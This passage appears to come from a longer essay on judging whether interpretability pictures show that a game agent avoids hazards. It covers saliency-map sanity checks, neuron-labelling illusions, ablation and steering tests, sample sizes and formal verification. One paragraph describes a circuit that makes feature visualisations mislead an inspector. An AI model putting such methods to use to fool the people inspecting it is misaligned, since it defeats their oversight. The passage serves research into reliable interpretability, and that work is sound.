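SARFA is a method meant to isolate effects on the chosen action. In three of the four games, it did best on advantage when the test covered pixels in black. The other methods regularly highlighted the on-screen score, which the researchers describe as a good indicator of a state's value, but none of the SARFA maps they examined did. A reader who wants to know about avoidance therefore needs to check first whether a method measures effects on a state's value or on the choice of action.

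### What it means to pass

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of the weight test depend on the images. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. Its earlier failure may therefore be partly due to the photographs, because even quite different networks may produce similar maps when a photograph has one large object and little else.

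CoinRun frames contain many objects, so results from photographs may not apply to them. Anyone who relies on saliency maps for a CoinRun agent should run the weight test on that agent's own frames.

People can also conclude too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a new kind of image classifier, found that the maps changed a great deal, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would also pass, because different weights would give different dots. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues point out that failing such a check is evidence against a method, but passing it does not guarantee that the method is trustworthy.

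### Whether the network represents a hazard

A map that depends on the trained weights may show that the saw affects the output, but the agent could be treating the saw as a landmark or something to collect. Researchers can also look inside the network for a saw detector, as they did with the CoinRun agent. This helps if they label the detector correctly, but both kinds of picture they use for labelling can mislead them.

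In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed a language model sentences from four collections and looked at the ten that activated each neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking documents, cards or radios out of bags and pockets. On average, each neuron they measured had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

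They also tried random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Two people examined each set of ten sentences, and the table shows how often both found a pattern:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Sentences picked at random | 29 | 14% |

The random directions looked as meaningful as the neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the network grouping similar sentences together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another.

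CoinRun frames with saws in the same place also resemble one another, so even an arbitrary direction might have saws in all ten of its top examples. This experiment used a language model, which is a very different network, so it doesn't show how often that happens in game agents. Researchers could easily check by finding the top dataset examples for random directions in the CoinRun network. They should also look for the saw pattern in a second set of frames, such as levels with different backgrounds.

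Images that researchers optimise to activate a feature can show something unrelated to what normally activates it. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small circuit containing a classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimised images. The circuit makes a unit copy one that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, and one that responds to doughnuts when the input is an optimised image. A researcher who visualised the unit would therefore see doughnuts. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer of an image classifier reduced its accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

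Somebody has to build such a circuit on purpose, so it matters mainly if the network's developer might want to deceive an inspector. But Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in an ordinary network. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by optimised images with those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, the similarity is 1 for two photographs of the same class and 0 for photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, so they activated the intended output mostly through different processing from the photographs.

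An optimised image shows only the input that gives a feature its highest or lowest activation. Suppose two features both reach their maximum activation of 1 for the same strange picture of a saw and their minimum of 0 for the same blank picture. Their optimised images are identical. But if one has an activation of 0.9 for the saws that occur in the game and the other has 0.1, only the first is much use as a saw detector.

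Geirhos and colleagues prove that this can happen with neural networks in general. If we know only a function's highest and lowest points, no rule for predicting its other values can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing halfway between the two. Such an image may still be right, but we need other evidence to know whether it is.

### Whether the representation changes the action

A network can contain information about saws that it doesn't use to choose actions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

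If training produced a saw detector, that is some evidence that the detector helps the agent get the coin. But training also rewards accurate value estimates, so the detector may be useful only for those.

### Whether the agent will avoid the hazard elsewhere

The final inference is from one frame to untested levels. The CoinRun agent's coin feature looked as convincing as its saw feature, but the agent ignored coins that were not in their usual place.

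The best reply is that training varied the saws' positions but not the coin's, which is a good reason to expect the agent to avoid saws in new levels from the same generator. But this reason comes from the training and the test scores, not the picture. It also doesn't cover anything that training kept the same, such as the saws' colour or their lack of movement.

### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

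A more modest defence of pictures is that they take little compute and help researchers choose what to test. Atrey and colleagues, despite their criticisms, recommend saliency maps as an exploratory tool, and Geirhos and colleagues give the same advice about optimised images. A blur map takes a few hundred runs of the network on a single frame, whereas the experiment that removed the CoinRun agent's saw feature involved testing each network on 10,000 whole levels.

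Pictures can also help people notice things they would otherwise miss. In their hint-pixel experiment, Greydanus and colleagues asked participants what they thought each agent was paying attention to. Without saliency maps, 67.7 per cent said that the agent relying on hints was watching the ball. With the maps, the same percentage chose the hint pixels. Someone who had seen only the videos without maps would have had little reason to test the pixels.

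This defence seems right, as long as the picture that suggested a hypothesis isn't also used as evidence for it. Suppose an agent ignores saws, but saws happen to be bright in 10 per cent of its maps. Someone who looks through 20 independent maps has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one bright saw to publish.

Even a picture that nobody selected may be weak evidence. Suppose saws appear bright for 90 per cent of agents that respond to them and for 60 per cent of agents that don't. One bright saw would then raise the probability that an agent responds to saws from 50 per cent to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent.

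### What people learned about Pac-Man agents

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell from pictures which of several Pac-Man agents had been trained to avoid ghosts. The agents were trained with different rewards. Participants saw either a summary of important moments or a random selection of moments, with or without saliency maps.

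People who saw the important moments understood the agents better. Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve their performance in most cases, although there was some evidence that they helped people work out what information an agent relied on. Choosing good scenes therefore mattered more than adding a heat map to each one. Similarly, Iyer and colleagues found that participants could match object maps to the game scenes they came from but were no better overall at predicting the next move.

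Later work tried pictures that show a change in behaviour. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained a generator to alter a frame as little as possible while making the agent choose a different action. In one example, Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest route to a pill, but does when the ghost is removed from the frame. A viewer can reasonably suspect that the ghost caused the detour. Highlighting the ghost in the original frame would not have shown that the agent acts differently without it.

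One of their agents earned a point for every step in which ghosts did not kill it. In their user study, these altered frames helped people work out the agents' strategies better than frames from the only earlier method did. But the generator determines what changes and may alter more than the ghost, so deleting the ghost in the game itself would be a cleaner test. Saulières notes that explanations based on such altered inputs are still under-represented in reinforcement-learning research.

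### Removing, moving and redrawing the hazard

The most direct test is to compare the action probabilities with and without the hazard. For a CoinRun agent, running the network once on each of the two frames gives the exact difference for that situation. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 across situations, their average over 100 independent situations has a standard error of 0.3 / √100, or 0.03. This takes much less computation than waiting for collisions.

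Deleting the saw shows whether it affects the agent's action. If the action also depends on the saw's position, moving the saw three squares to the right should make the agent jump about three squares later.

However, an agent with the rule "jump when a saw is near" would pass both tests. To find out whether the agent has learned anything broader, a researcher could hang a saw above the path, so that walking is safe and jumping is fatal. An agent that follows the rule would jump into the saw. This would show that "has learned to avoid saws" is too broad a description, though the agent might still avoid ordinary saws.

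Redrawing objects shows which parts of the saw's appearance the agent uses. An agent that relies on colour would run into a saw that has been recoloured but is still deadly. One that relies on appearance in general would jump over a harmless box drawn to look like a saw. If the agent fails with the recoloured saw, the researcher should also recolour something harmless, because any unfamiliar colour might disrupt the network.

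### Removing a feature or switching it on

Ablating the CoinRun agent's saw feature gave a clear result, because the agent then hit far more saws. If an ablation changes nothing, the conclusion is less clear, because the network may have a second detector. Suppose that features A and B both respond to saws, and that the jumping score increases by

4 × max(A, B)

When a saw is in view, A and B are both 1 and the score rises by 4. If the researcher removes only A or only B, the other is still 1 and the score still rises by 4. Each ablation suggests that the removed feature doesn't matter, but removing both would leave the agent with no response to saws.

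The opposite change, steering, switches a feature on or strengthens it. Combining the two tests separates cases that ablation alone can't, as this table shows for a network in which A and B are the only features that could detect saws:

| How the network uses A and B | Saw present, A removed | No saw, A switched on |
|---|---|---|
| A alone causes the jump | Doesn't jump | Jumps |
| Either one is enough | Jumps | Jumps |
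| Both are necessary | Doesn't jump | Doesn't jump |
| B alone causes the jump | Jumps | Doesn't jump |

In a real network, a feature may change the probability of jumping only a little. Switching a feature on too strongly can also push the network into a state that never occurs in play. Any change to the network therefore needs a control, such as an equally large change in a random direction.

Researchers have recently begun steering robots in this way. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. One part of each layer computes a weighted sum,

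Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

where the vectors wᵢ are fixed and their weights fᵢ(x) depend on the input x. The researchers labelled the vectors by the words that each one makes most likely. They then set the weights of a chosen group, such as those related to "fast" or "slow", to a fixed number while the robot was working.

In ten simulated tasks, the robot's hand moved 27.73 per cent further on average when the researchers steered the "fast" groups than when they steered the "slow" ones. Steering groups related to "up" raised the hand by 0.098 on average when applied to all the layers, but by only 0.007 when applied to just the early ones. A steering test may therefore fail only because someone steered the wrong layers.

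They also steered a physical robot arm and compared the effect with randomly chosen vectors and with adding a word such as "low" to the instruction. These are good controls, but the experiments cover speed, height and direction in tasks that involve moving objects such as a toy penguin, so they don't test whether steering helps a robot avoid a hazard. For example, a slower arm might hit a person's hand less hard but just as often.

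Häon and colleagues mention "careful" as another concept a group of vectors might represent. One could test hazard avoidance by putting an obstacle in the arm's way, steering that group, and counting both collisions and completed tasks.

### How many episodes to count

An ablation can also seem to have no effect because the researcher tested too few levels. Even a perfect record rules out less than people might expect. If an agent has no contacts in n independent episodes, the highest contact rate p that is still compatible with this at the 95 per cent level satisfies

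(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an agent hits no saws in 300 episodes, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its hit rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or just under 1 per cent. For n episodes without a hit, the bound is approximately 3/n. Ruling out a rate as high as the original CoinRun agent's 0.37 per cent would therefore take about 810 levels without a hit.

Comparing two agents takes far more. Let p₁ and p₂ be their true contact rates. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent significance level, the approximate number of levels per agent is

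n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose that an ablation doubles the contact rate from 0.37 to 0.74 per cent. Then

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.01103 / 0.0037² ≈ 6,300

Someone who tested each network on only 1,000 levels would expect about four contacts from one and seven from the other, and would detect the doubling only about one time in five. Detecting an increase half as large, from 0.37 to 0.555 per cent, would take about 21,000 levels per network.

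Large effects can be detected with far fewer levels. Testing each network on 100 levels would almost certainly have been enough to detect the rise in saw deaths after the CoinRun edit. The 10,000 levels were more useful for checking that the edit had not affected the much rarer deaths from other hazards.

These calculations apply to one trained network. Another agent trained in the same way might have learned something different, and testing the first agent on more levels wouldn't reveal this. Claims about a training method require testing several separately trained agents. It also helps to record how many saws each agent came close to, because an agent that gets stuck early will touch few saws even if it hasn't learned to avoid them.

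### Checking every input

Counting contacts covers only the situations that came up. Formal verification is an attempt to prove a statement about every input in a specified set, such as that a robot never drives forward when its sensors detect a wall directly ahead. A program searches the set mathematically for a counterexample and either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

The small robot from the discussion of weights shows how this works. Its score for turning right minus its score for turning left is

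D = 2 max(0, o) − max(0, g) − 4 max(0, o + g − 1)

where o measures an obstacle on the left and g a goal on the left. Let g be any number from 0 to 1, and suppose we want to prove that the robot is more likely to turn right whenever o = 1. Since g can't be negative, the formula becomes

D = 2 − g − 4g = 2 − 5g

D is negative if g is above 0.4, so the statement is false and g = 0.5 is a counterexample. But we have also proved that the robot favours turning right for every g below 0.4, which no number of test runs could have proved.

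*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) used verification to choose between trained policies for robots that have to reach a target without a map. Verification showed that some policies could collide with obstacles or get caught in endless loops, and experiments with a physical robot confirmed that the policies ruled out were flawed. Verification also identified overly cautious policies, which a count of collisions alone would have favoured.

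A proof covers only the statement and the inputs that somebody specified. A robot proven never to drive forward into a wall directly ahead may still turn into one beside it. A counterexample may also be a combination of sensor readings that never occurs in practice. The method suits robots with a few distance sensors, because "a wall within 20 centimetres" is easy to express as a range of numbers. For CoinRun, somebody would first have to define mathematically which 64-by-64 images contain a saw.
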